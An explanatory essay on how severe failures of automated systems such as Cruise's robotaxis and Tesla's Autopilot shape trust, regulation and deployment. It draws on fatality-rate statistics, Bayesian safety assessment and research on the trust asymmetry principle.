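# How single severe failures reshape trust in and deployment of automated systems

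## What counts as a severe failure, and what can change after one

Automated systems such as aircraft autopilots, driverless taxis and AI chatbots do work that people once did. Whether people keep using them depends partly on how well they perform, and a common view is that one severe failure outweighs years of good service. Researchers call this trust asymmetry, the claim that a failure lowers trust more than a comparable success raises it. Of two American cases, one fits this claim much better than the other.

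On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, who suffered serious injuries, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* (2023). Twenty-two days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while a human driver watches the road, was involved in many more casualties but stayed on sale for longer. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, closed its main Autopilot investigation in April 2024. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) lists at least 13 fatal crashes, with 14 deaths, in which drivers' misuse of the system apparently played a part.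 Tesla sold Autopilot until January 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026), and then discontinued it only for new orders in the United States and Canada. Existing owners kept the software, and it remained standard on new Teslas in Europe, according to AutoConnectedCar's *RIP Telsa AutoPilot* (2026).

California stopped Cruise's driverless service within weeks of one injury, while Autopilot stayed on sale after 14 deaths. The comparison is rough. NHTSA's investigation covered about two million cars, so Autopilot's exposure (the amount of use in which a failure could occur) was very large, and a death rate can't be calculated without the miles driven. The DMV also acted against Cruise both because it judged the cars unsafe and because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Still, the gap is wide enough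 to need explaining, and the first difference to examine is who was driving.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

The car industry uses a standard, SAE J3016, that sorts automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The main divide is between Levels 2 and 3. According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a one-page public handout, up to Level 2 "you are driving", even with your feet off the pedals. From Level 3 upward "you are not driving" while the system is on, even if you sit in the driver's seat.

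Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which means it can steer and control speed at the same time. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report certain crashes, states that the human at Level 2 must stay "fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a human must be ready to take over when it signals. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within set limits, such as one city, and the people inside are passengers. PAVE's example of Level 4 is a local driverless taxi.

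A driver assistance system steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible. A driverless system drives with no human inside the car ready to take over. The distinction matters after a crash because with driver assistance there is always a human driver who might also be at fault, whereas a passenger in the back of a driverless taxi can hardly be blamed for how it drove. In its account of Autopilot, NHTSA blamed both the drivers, who misused the system, and Tesla, whose weak checks on their attention made the misuse foreseeable.

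The two companies also faced different legal rules, which may explain as much as the psychology does. Cruise needed state permits to run driverless cars, and the California DMV could suspend them immediately. Tesla's cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), so the department instead acted against the company's manufacturer and dealer licenses over misleading advertising. The marketing at issue dated from May 2021, and the decision came in December 2025. Tesla then avoided a 30-day suspension by dropping the name "Autopilot" from its California marketing. A regulator may look more alarmed when it can act quickly, regardless of how dangerous it thinks the system is.

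### Severe failures and near misses

A severe failure is one that causes, or could plainly have caused, death, serious injury or harm on a comparable scale. It is harder to judge what could plainly have caused such harm, and aviation investigators have the most practice at it. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, in its *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), classes an event as an accident if, among other things, someone dies or is seriously injured. Serious injuries include, for example, those requiring more than 48 hours in hospital and any fracture other than a simple one of the fingers, toes or nose. A "serious incident" is an event whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident, such as a near collision or an attempted landing on an occupied runway. Under the international rule cited in SKYbrary's *Reportable Incidents* (2026), accidents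 and serious incidents differ only in their result.

To judge how close an incident came to being an accident, Hong Kong's air accident investigators, the AAIA, consider the most credible way it could have escalated and how effective the remaining defenses were. If few or none remained, the probability of an accident may have been high. The same test can be applied to cars. Suppose a driverless taxi runs a red light at full speed and misses a cyclist by a meter because the cyclist happened to brake. This failure is severe because nothing in the taxi's own design prevented a death. A taxi that sits through a green light and delays the drivers behind it has also failed, but not severely.

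Other rules define seriousness differently, so counts of "serious" events are hard to compare across industries. NHTSA's reporting order is based on outcomes, and companies must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital for treatment, sets off an air bag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car being hit. For cars with automated driving systems (Level 3 and above), a tow-away is also enough to require a report. Many of these crashes are much less serious than a severe failure. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* covers more kinds of harm. Its definition of "serious incident" includes death, serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of the legal duties that protect fundamental rights. But the incident must lead to one of these harms, directly or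 indirectly, so the red-light taxi would not qualify.

Near misses also make the reaction to a system diverge from the evidence about it. An automated taxi that narrowly misses a cyclist has shown the same defect as one that hits the cyclist, and an engineer should learn the same lesson from both, but the public will probably hear only about the collision.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

A severe failure first changes trust, which is harder to define than the failure itself. The standard definition comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automated equipment. Trust is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Both conditions matter because someone who has nothing at stake, or who already knows what will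 happen, doesn't need trust.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior, the actual use of a system or acceptance of its output. They connect the two with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behavior if circumstances allow. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people for ratings and reliance by watching what they do.

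Trust in an automated system and use of it can change separately. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Suppose a nurse reads that a driverless taxi has injured someone, and her rating of the taxis falls from eight out of ten to three. She still takes one home that night, as she has every week for a year, because her shift ends after the last bus and a taxi with a driver costs twice as much. A survey would show the drop in her trust, but the company's trip log would not. People can also trust a system without using it. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on, or who find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance.

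Surveys taken after a severe failure measure attitudes, while sales and trip counts measure behavior under constraints such as price and habit, so neither can substitute for the other. Autopilot's continued sales do not prove that buyers trusted it as much as before. Some may have taken it because it came with the car.

A fall in trust is sometimes justified. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system really is. Trust above that level is overtrust, which leads to misuse. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Trust below the calibrated level is distrust, which leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Whether a failure does damage by lowering trust therefore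 depends on how much people trusted the system before. NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. For a driver who expected too much, a frightening news report may have been a useful correction.

Lee and See add two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely differences in trust follow differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in a system's capability barely changes users' trust. Specificity is how narrowly trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A driver with highly specific trust might rely on lane-keeping on a dry highway and switch it off in the rain. If a driver instead has a single opinion of the entire car, a failure in any part lowers trust in all of it.

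Lee and See also sort the information on which people base their trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A crash is information about performance. A company that misleads its regulator about a crash also gives information about its motives, and Lee and See cite research in which trust suffered particularly when a manager's actions did not match their stated intentions. One of the DMV's two complaints against Cruise falls under performance and the other under purpose. The Cruise suspension is therefore weak evidence about how a regulator would treat a crash that a company reported fully and at once.

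### Four parties, and what each can do

The nurse's decision to take the taxi is one of several decisions that follow a severe failure. Users decide whether to use the system again. The wider public, including people who never chose the system but share a road with it, can complain, sue and vote. Regulators can demand changes or take away permission to operate. The company can carry on, change the product or stop.

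Regulators, companies and users can each change their minds independently. The DMV's order against Cruise applied only to California and still let the company test there with a safety driver. Cruise went further and halted its robotaxis across the United States, according to *Cruise Shuts Down Self Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns*. Regulators may also differ among themselves. The DMV shares authority over driverless cars with the California Public Utilities Commission, and in *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the San Francisco City Attorney praised the DMV and pressed the commission to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion. None of these decisions shows what Cruise's riders thought. Trips fall to zero when a service stops, however much its customers liked it, so the end of a deployment is poor evidence that users' trust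 collapsed.

The parties can also withdraw a system, which takes it out of service, or restrict it, which removes only some functions, places or users. Since April 2026, California's rules have explicitly allowed the DMV to limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars may run (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). These options give the regulator less reason to stop a service outright, so the same crash might now bring a lighter penalty even if officials found it just as alarming.

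Official terms can mislead. The Autopilot recall of December 2023 was an online software update that gave drivers more warnings, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Investigates Whether Tesla Autopilot Recall Did Enough*. The cars stayed on the road with Autopilot in them, although in everyday speech "recall" suggests a withdrawal. Under the EU AI Act, a "recall" includes taking a system out of service, while a "withdrawal" keeps a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. In 2026, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot to new North American buyers but let existing owners keep it. This resembles what the Act calls a withdrawal and what most people would call a restriction.

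### The asymmetry claim in three parts

People who say that trust is slow to build and quick to lose usually combine three separate claims, about how much trust is lost, how long the loss lasts and how widely it spreads. Each claim needs its own evidence, and each may be true of how people rate their trust in a system but not of how much they use it, or true of the public but not of the regulator.

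The simplest difference between failures and successes is that one failure changes trust more than one success does. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, found this pattern when 75 people rated their trust in an automated aid after each trial of a picture-recognition task. Trust dropped more when the person's final answer was also wrong. A wrong recommendation in this task is far less serious than a fatal crash. If an aid is right nine times in ten and a user's trust stays level over the long run, each failure has to lower trust nine times as much as each success raises it. A user with perfectly calibrated trust could show that pattern, so a difference in size alone cannot separate an overreaction from sensible learning. Testing the claim also requires a careful definition of "a success of similar weight", because one uneventful taxi ride is not equivalent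 to one death.

The claim about duration is that trust stays below its old level even after the system is working well again. Testing this requires measuring trust repeatedly and accounting for what happened between measurements, since people have no chance to regain trust in a system they can't use. If ratings recover after a few weeks of uneventful service, the claim fails for that case, however steep the first drop. Prior trust may also reduce the loss. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), a pair of surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, found evidence that people's existing trust in an industry mattered, as did whether the news was good or bad.

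Spread, or spillover, is the loss of trust in other systems or companies because one of them failed. Low specificity in Lee and See's sense would make it more likely, because a person with a single opinion of "self-driving cars" would apply one company's crash to all of them. Testing for spillover requires ratings or usage figures from before and after the event for a system that did not fail. Some spillover is reasonable. If two companies' taxis rely on similar sensors and software, a crash by one is a fair reason to doubt the other, but hardly a reason to distrust an airliner's autopilot.

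## How much one failure should change a safety estimate

People overreact to a severe failure only if they lower their trust by more than the failure justifies. When safety is measured in deaths per mile driven, statisticians can estimate how large a drop is justified. They compare how likely the failure would be if the system were safe with how likely it would be if the system were dangerous. The result depends heavily on how far the system had driven before the failure.

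### The Poisson model and the rule of three

The simplest calculation uses the Poisson model, a formula for counting rare events. It assumes that the events are independent and equally likely in every mile. If crashes involving a driverless fleet kill λ people per mile on average, and the fleet drives n miles, the expected number of deaths is μ = λn. The probability of exactly k deaths is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

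If the expected number of deaths is μ, the probability of seeing none is e^(−μ), which falls to 5% when μ is about 3. This gives the "rule of three", which says that after n miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence bound on the death rate is about 3/n per mile. A fleet with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. At this confidence level, 3 million miles without a death therefore rule out only rates above one death per million miles, which is about 90 times the American average for human drivers.

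*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, used nearly the same formula to calculate how much test driving would show that a driverless car is safe. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. If some deaths occurred, estimating a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same cars.

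Less serious events give an answer sooner. For reported injuries, which occurred 77 times per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, already found 68% fewer crashes per mile for Waymo's robotaxis than for human drivers. A low crash rate is encouraging, but a car could avoid most small collisions and still have a rare fault that causes fatal crashes.

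Derek Jones, a software engineer, called Kalra and Paddock's 400-year figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. In a mailing-list reply, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini (2025) answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use in the first place. Whether a system already in mass use has been safe is a different, easier question. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, but it was already running a commercial service by then.

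### One death at different mileages

The same model can measure what a single death reveals. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, down from 1.26 in 2023. Take two hypotheses about a driverless fleet: that its death rate equals this human average, and that its rate is ten times as high. Suppose the fleet's first death comes after 2.5 million miles. The expected number of deaths over that distance is 0.0275 at the human rate and 0.275 at ten times the human rate. The ratio of the two Poisson probabilities for one death is

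10 × e^(−(0.275 − 0.0275)) ≈ 7.8

so the record favors the worse hypothesis by 7.8 to 1. If the single death comes in 270 million miles instead, the worse hypothesis predicts about 30 deaths and the human rate about 3. The record then favors the human rate by about 40 billion to 1. Nobody should take that figure literally, since the chance that the model itself is wrong is far larger than one in 40 billion, but the direction is clear.

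| Miles driven, with one death | Deaths expected at the human rate | Deaths expected at ten times that rate | Which hypothesis the record favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 0.03 | 0.3 | Ten times the human rate, by 7.8 to 1 |
| 23 million | 0.25 | 2.5 | Neither |
| 100 million | 1.1 | 11 | The human rate, by about 2,000 to 1 |
| 270 million | 3 | 30 | The human rate, by about 40 billion to 1 |

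The death multiplies the odds in favor of the worse hypothesis by ten, however far the fleet has driven. Miles without a death lower those odds, and about 23 million of them cancel out one death. For this pair of hypotheses, that is roughly what "a success of similar weight" means, and it equals more than four million taxi rides of five miles each.

A good record may also justify less confidence than it seems to. Without the death, 2.5 million miles would have favored the human rate by only 1.3 to 1, even if a small fleet had taken years to drive them. Strigini (2021) asked how anyone could tell whether a car with 1 million death-free miles would kill fewer than one person per 100 million miles, and added, "if you had fatalities, the answer is easy".

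How confident people should be after the death also depends on how confident they were before, so two people can reasonably react very differently to the same crash. Someone who was 90% sure, before the fleet began driving, that it would match the human rate should be about 54% sure after a death at 2.5 million miles. Someone who was 99.9% sure should still be 99.2% sure.

The choice of human benchmark makes only a modest difference. In NHTSA's 2025 estimates, state death rates range from 0.47 per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, but using either figure changes the 7.8 only to about 9 or 7. Telling good systems apart is harder. One death in 270 million miles favors a fleet ten times safer than human drivers over one that only matches them by just 1.4 to 1 or so, which means a record long enough to rule out a disastrous system can still be too short to establish a large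 improvement.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

The calculation gives every death the same weight, and does the same for every mile. Investigators usually know more than the number of deaths and miles, and the other details can weaken or strengthen the case against a system.

A crash is weaker evidence against an automated system when the system did little to cause it. According to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, in most Waymo crashes the Waymo was following the rules and a human driver was breaking them, for example by speeding or running a red light. But the average for human drivers also includes crashes they didn't cause, so an analyst comparing the two should exclude blameless crashes from both or from neither.

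A single failure is stronger evidence when cars share software, because they may all make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas one person's fatal mistake reveals little about other drivers. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported that on November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Waymo said that its recent freeway incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The Poisson model would treat the three entries as independent events, although they probably had one cause. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, relaxed this assumption with a model in which the chance of a failure can differ just after another failure. Shared software also allows a fix to reach every car at once.

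A failure can also expose a danger that earlier driving had barely tested. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles, only 20,000 of them in snow, and its first death happens in snow. Its overall death rate is close to the human average, but the miles on dry roads are little evidence of how safe it is in snow. One death in 20,000 snow miles is about 800 times as likely if the fleet's risk in snow is a thousand times the human level than if it equals the human level. The fleet may be safe enough in most conditions but far too dangerous in snow, in which case restricting it makes more sense than withdrawing it. However, almost any crash looks damning if an analyst describes its circumstances narrowly enough, so this reasoning should apply only to dangers that were plausible before the crash.

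Even a complete count of failures can mislead if it omits their type. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes to stop it. The software can fail by braking for no reason or by letting a dangerous move go ahead. They found that when the data do not distinguish between these failures, even an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

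Finally, one crash can disprove the reasoning behind a deployment. Waymo and companies in several other industries use safety cases. In *Written Testimony* to the US Senate, Peña (2026) defined a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a safety case relies on the claim that a backup system always stops the car when the main software fails. A single crash in which the main software failed and the backup did nothing disproves that claim, and no number of safe miles can restore it. A regulator who suspends the service until the company has a better argument may be acting reasonably, even if the fleet's death rate is still below the average for human drivers.

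### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors rarely judge a new car on its mileage alone, since they also know something about its design and testing. In Bayesian inference, an assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible death rate, and revises it as evidence comes in. But few assessors can justify a complete prior, and when deaths are rare, an arbitrary prior can largely determine the estimate.

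*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem for driverless cars with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. A theorem then identifies the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the lowest confidence in the car's safety.

In the paper's main example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets a design goal of being 100 times as safe as human drivers. The assessor also accepts that no car can do better than one death per 10^15 miles, because tires and engines sometimes fail. This assessor needs 69 million death-free miles to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in the design goal needs 476 million.

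Suppose someone dies in a crash just after the car completes its 69 million miles. Zhao and colleagues considered a company that has no evidence of a design fault, attributes the crash to bad luck and asks to keep testing until it can make the same claim again. With the inputs above, their formula requires about 1.5 billion more death-free miles. The standard method behind the rule of three requires far fewer, about 435 million miles in total with one death, which is 160 million more than with none.

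The difference comes from the pessimistic prior, the one that gives the lowest confidence after a death. Under that prior, a car that meets its design goal is almost perfect, with a rate near one death per 10^15 miles. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so a death shifts nearly all the probability to the dangerous alternatives. Similarly, a rider who trusts a taxi because it supposedly can't fail should lose more confidence after a death than one who expected occasional deaths.

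The figure of 1.5 billion extra miles depends heavily on the assumed best possible death rate, which hardly anyone could check. If that rate is one death per 10^12 miles instead, the figure falls to about 850 million miles, although the assumption made no difference before the death. The figure is best treated as the evidence needed to satisfy a very cautious assessor, and it is too severe as a guide to what riders should believe. Under this method, a long record also reduces the effect of a single death. If the car had already driven about 1.6 billion miles when the first death occurred, the claim that it was as safe as human drivers would still have held at 95% confidence.

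Strigini compares the problem to certifying a new airliner. Most large airliners have had low accident rates, but regulators must judge in advance whether a new type will match them or will be one of the few that kill many passengers before engineers fix the design. An early crash makes the second possibility more likely, and the new type has not flown enough to offset that evidence.

### When the software has changed

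All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, but companies keep updating driverless cars. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised this objection to Waymo's safety figures in Sataua's article. Waymo constantly changes its software and vehicles, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Strigini concedes that the assumption is normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful. A company that can't support its safety claim when all its miles count fully can't support it when some count for less.

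The strictest response is to discard the miles driven before the system changed. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report that the safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. They consider this too harsh. Small changes can make a system much less reliable but seldom do, so the old miles are still relevant but weaker evidence.

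The more confident an assessor is that an update did no harm, the more the old version's miles count as evidence for the new one. Zhao and colleagues calculated this effect for a car whose old version had driven 69 million death-free miles. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse can count all the old miles and needs no further driving. At 99% confidence, the new version needs about 19 million death-free miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed when it had no earlier miles to count. The requirement is higher because the assessor had direct reasons to trust the old version's design, but believes only that the new one is probably no worse. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) also found that old miles can add substantially to confidence,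 especially while the new version has little experience of its own.

The objection is therefore strong when an update is poorly tested, but much weaker when there is good evidence that the update is safe. Peña testified that Waymo releases no software update without an internal safety review. Such a review could justify high confidence, but Salako and colleagues argue that the level of that confidence should reflect how often similar fixes have made systems less reliable. A general trend of improvement is not enough because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, failures can become rarer over several years even though some updates make the car worse, and a forecast based on the trend would not reveal a bad update until the next failure.

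An update that makes the old version's safe miles weaker evidence can also weaken the evidence from its fatal crash, but only if the update removed the cause, which is hard to establish in advance. After similar freeway incidents in May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway rides, made changes and gradually resumed them from late July. The three cars entered the construction closure near Burlingame just over three months later.

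## Why a machine's failure may weigh more than its successes

A death should count more heavily against a driverless fleet the less the fleet has driven, but hardly anyone who hears about a crash considers the distance. Most people learn of the crash from the news and have never used the system. Psychologists were studying how people respond to such news long before driverless taxis existed. Much of their early work concerned nuclear power, which the public also knew mainly through reports of accidents.

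### Slovic's asymmetry principle

In 1987 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people react to an accident partly according to its "signal value", meaning what it suggests about future accidents. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which Slovic co-wrote, illustrates the idea with a train wreck, which can kill many people but cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because everyone thinks they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign that nobody fully understands or controls the danger.

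A driverless taxi is unfamiliar in the same way. A crash involving driver assistance looks more like the road accidents people already know, which may be one reason a single Cruise injury caused more disruption than many Autopilot deaths. Paying attention to signal value can be reasonable, because when cars share software, one car's failure is evidence about the others.

Slovic's broader asymmetry principle, published in 1993, holds that trust is "typically created rather slowly, but it can be destroyed in an instant" by one mishap or mistake. *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998) describes the questionnaire behind the principle. Respondents read 45 news items about a fictitious nuclear plant and rated how much each item, considered on its own, would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management. Some items came in opposed pairs, such as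 good and poor record keeping.

Slovic originally reported only how many people chose the most extreme answers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reanalyzed the full data from 103 respondents. On a scale from −7 to +7, the average bad item lowered trust by 4.73 points and the average good item raised it by 3.07. Bad news therefore had a larger effect, about one and a half times that of good news, but it was far from destroying trust in an instant.

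Among the individual items, falsified records and employees drunk on the job damaged trust most. A serious accident that the staff brought under control was among the bad-news items that damaged it least. Five years without problems raised trust less than training employees carefully or giving a local board the authority to close the plant. In Lee and See's terms, respondents cared more about process and purpose than about performance. This fits poorly with the popular version of the asymmetry claim, in which one accident wipes out years of good service, because respondents gave little weight to either the controlled accident or the good service.

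### Social amplification of risk

An accident's effects go beyond individual reactions. Kasperson and colleagues proposed that information about a danger passes through "amplification stations", which include scientists, news media, government agencies, activist groups and circles of friends. Each station can strengthen or weaken the message before passing it on. Alarm tends to grow when coverage is heavy or dramatic, when experts dispute the facts in public, and when the subject carries strong associations, as nuclear power does with mushroom clouds. The public's response then has consequences such as new regulations, lost sales and higher insurance costs, which can spread to companies that had nothing to do with the accident.

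Their main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. They judged that the radiation it released would probably kill nobody. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and reduced the operation of reactors worldwide. Some of the response may even have added to the danger, because operators shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, and those are the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

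A cheese recall shows spillover more clearly. Switzerland recalled 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or because of bacterial contamination. French producers of the same cheese at first celebrated their rival's trouble, but worldwide consumption then fell by more than 25%, including consumption of the French cheese. This is evidence of behavior rather than stated attitudes, though buyers could easily replace the cheese with another product.

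Messages about a risk can also weaken as they spread. Kasperson and colleagues pointed to radon gas in homes, smoking and driving without a seat belt, all of which kill people without causing much alarm. The framework therefore allows for both outcry and indifference, but it doesn't predict which will occur. Kasperson and colleagues called it "fledgling" and left open whether a full theory would ever predict particular controversies.

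They also denied that there is a "true" risk which the public distorts. That is hard to accept for a fleet's death rate, which doesn't depend on what people think of it. But they were right that an accident does harm beyond its casualties. A company that plans for a crash by counting only injuries and repairs leaves out the possible loss of its whole service, and perhaps of its competitors' services too.

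### What people believed before the news

Several psychologists suspected that Slovic's result had as much to do with nuclear power as with trust. Many people already disliked nuclear power, so the bad news in the questionnaire also confirmed their opinions. The ratings could therefore have come from a negativity bias, which gives bad news more weight because it is bad, or from a confirmatory bias, which gives more weight to whatever agrees with existing beliefs.

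To separate them, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, which most of the British public opposed. Bad news again had more effect than good news overall. But people with clear views for or against the technology interpreted the news to suit those views, as a confirmatory bias predicts. Bad news had a greater effect that prior opinion couldn't explain only among people with intermediate views. The asymmetry principle may therefore matter most for new technologies, on which many people have yet to make up their minds.

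Cvetkovich and colleagues had found something similar in *New Information and Social Trust*. People who distrusted the nuclear or food industry expressed less trust than others, whether the news was good or bad. Those who distrusted nuclear power found bad news more informative than good news, and more informative than trusting respondents found it. Different initial levels of trust can explain different levels after the same news, but treating a report as stronger evidence simply because it agrees with what one already thought is harder to justify.

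The effect can even reverse in a different industry. In *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, White and Eiser (2005) presented good and bad items as news about either nuclear power or the pharmaceutical industry, which their participants viewed less negatively. Bad news had more effect when it was about nuclear power, but good news had more effect when it was about pharmaceuticals. Eiser and White describe the same pattern for food additives. Bad news about colorings had more effect than good news only on people who already disliked them, while good news about vitamins tended to have more effect than bad news.

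The 1986 Chernobyl disaster offers a real-world check on these invented stories. Eiser and two colleagues happened to have sent out a survey about nuclear power shortly before it, and they contacted the same people again afterward. Opposition had grown both to a plant about 16 kilometers away and to building new ones. But the shift was modest, and people's attitudes before the accident still strongly predicted their attitudes after it. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compared two small surveys from just before and just after the disaster. Respondents dreaded nuclear power more after the disaster but rated the severity of its risks lower. Neither study recorded a collapse of trust in nuclear power, although Chernobyl was an excellent candidate for causing one.

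### How much the news reveals

White and Eiser also sorted Slovic's items by breadth. Some described a single event, such as an accident, while others described a policy that would affect many events, such as careful selection and training of staff. Psychologists call news diagnostic when it helps to tell a trustworthy party from an untrustworthy one, and a policy ought to be more diagnostic than a single event because it covers more behavior. White and Eiser then ran a new experiment with items written to make the distinction between events and policies clearer. The first two rows below use Slovic's seven-point range in each direction, and the last two use a three-point range.

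| News about a nuclear plant | Good news raised trust by | Bad news lowered trust by |
|---|---|---|
| Single events, Slovic's data | 2.50 | 5.10 |
| Policies, Slovic's data | 3.64 | 4.35 |
| Single events, new experiment | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| Policies, new experiment | 1.69 | 1.68 |

For single events, bad news had about twice the effect of good news in both sets of data. For policies, the difference was small in Slovic's data and absent in the new experiment, although that experiment was small. Even for pharmaceuticals, a single bad event outweighed a single good one. A severe failure is a single bad event, so the asymmetry still applies to it despite this criticism. The results do suggest that a company could win back more trust with a credible new policy than with a good deed.

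Slovic's explanation for the difference was that an accident or a lie is a definite incident, whereas good performance is hard to divide into separate events. He asked, for example, how many positive events one day of safe operation at a nuclear plant should count as. For cars, the Poisson model provides a way to weigh miles driven without a death against a death, but news readers don't have that model, and newspapers don't report the millions of miles without a death.

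Diagnosticity can also create an asymmetry without any bias. Suppose 95% of well-run plants keep good records, and so do 60% of badly run ones. A reader who starts out 50% confident that a plant is well run should become 61% confident if its records are good, but only 11% confident if they are poor. Poor records change the reader's confidence more than three times as much as good records do, because most plants of both kinds keep good records.

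The same logic can favor good news. Suppose that 20% of well-run plants would let a local board close them, but only 2% of badly run plants would. News of such a board should raise a reader's confidence that the plant is well run from 50% to 91%, while news that there is none should lower it only to 45%. These figures are invented, but a difference like this may explain why the local board headed Slovic's list of good news. Researchers can't show that lopsided ratings are an overreaction without knowing how often good and bad systems produce each kind of news, which questionnaires like Slovic's don't measure.

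Some errors don't lower trust at all. *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers* (White and Eiser, 2006) reports two experiments on how trust changes when managers judge a possible danger rightly or wrongly, and then either tell the public or keep quiet. Being right mattered less than being cautious and open. In the nuclear version, managers who shut the plant and warned residents because of an alarm that proved faulty gained more trust than managers who openly reported a real danger. Trust fell heavily only when managers missed a real danger and were not open about it. Missing a danger and admitting it did much less harm.

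Conchie and Burns (2008) surveyed 393 student nurses for *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations* and found that their trust in the management of risks at work also depended on how openly managers communicated. For a driverless taxi, the closest equivalent to an openly admitted false alarm might be an unnecessary stop that the company explains. One such stop might reassure people, but Eiser and White tested only single events and doubted that the public would be as patient with a series of false alarms.

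### Forgiveness and blame

All of these studies were about trust in people, mostly managers, and none compared a machine's error with the same error by a person. Later experiments did, and some found that people judged the machine less harshly. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) studied how consumers respond when an error by a company's algorithm causes harm. According to the American Marketing Association's summary of the research, *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), people were more forgiving of marketing failures by algorithms than by humans. The company's reputation suffered less because people held an algorithm less responsible for the harm than they would a person. They also responded less negatively when the algorithm was under technological supervision.

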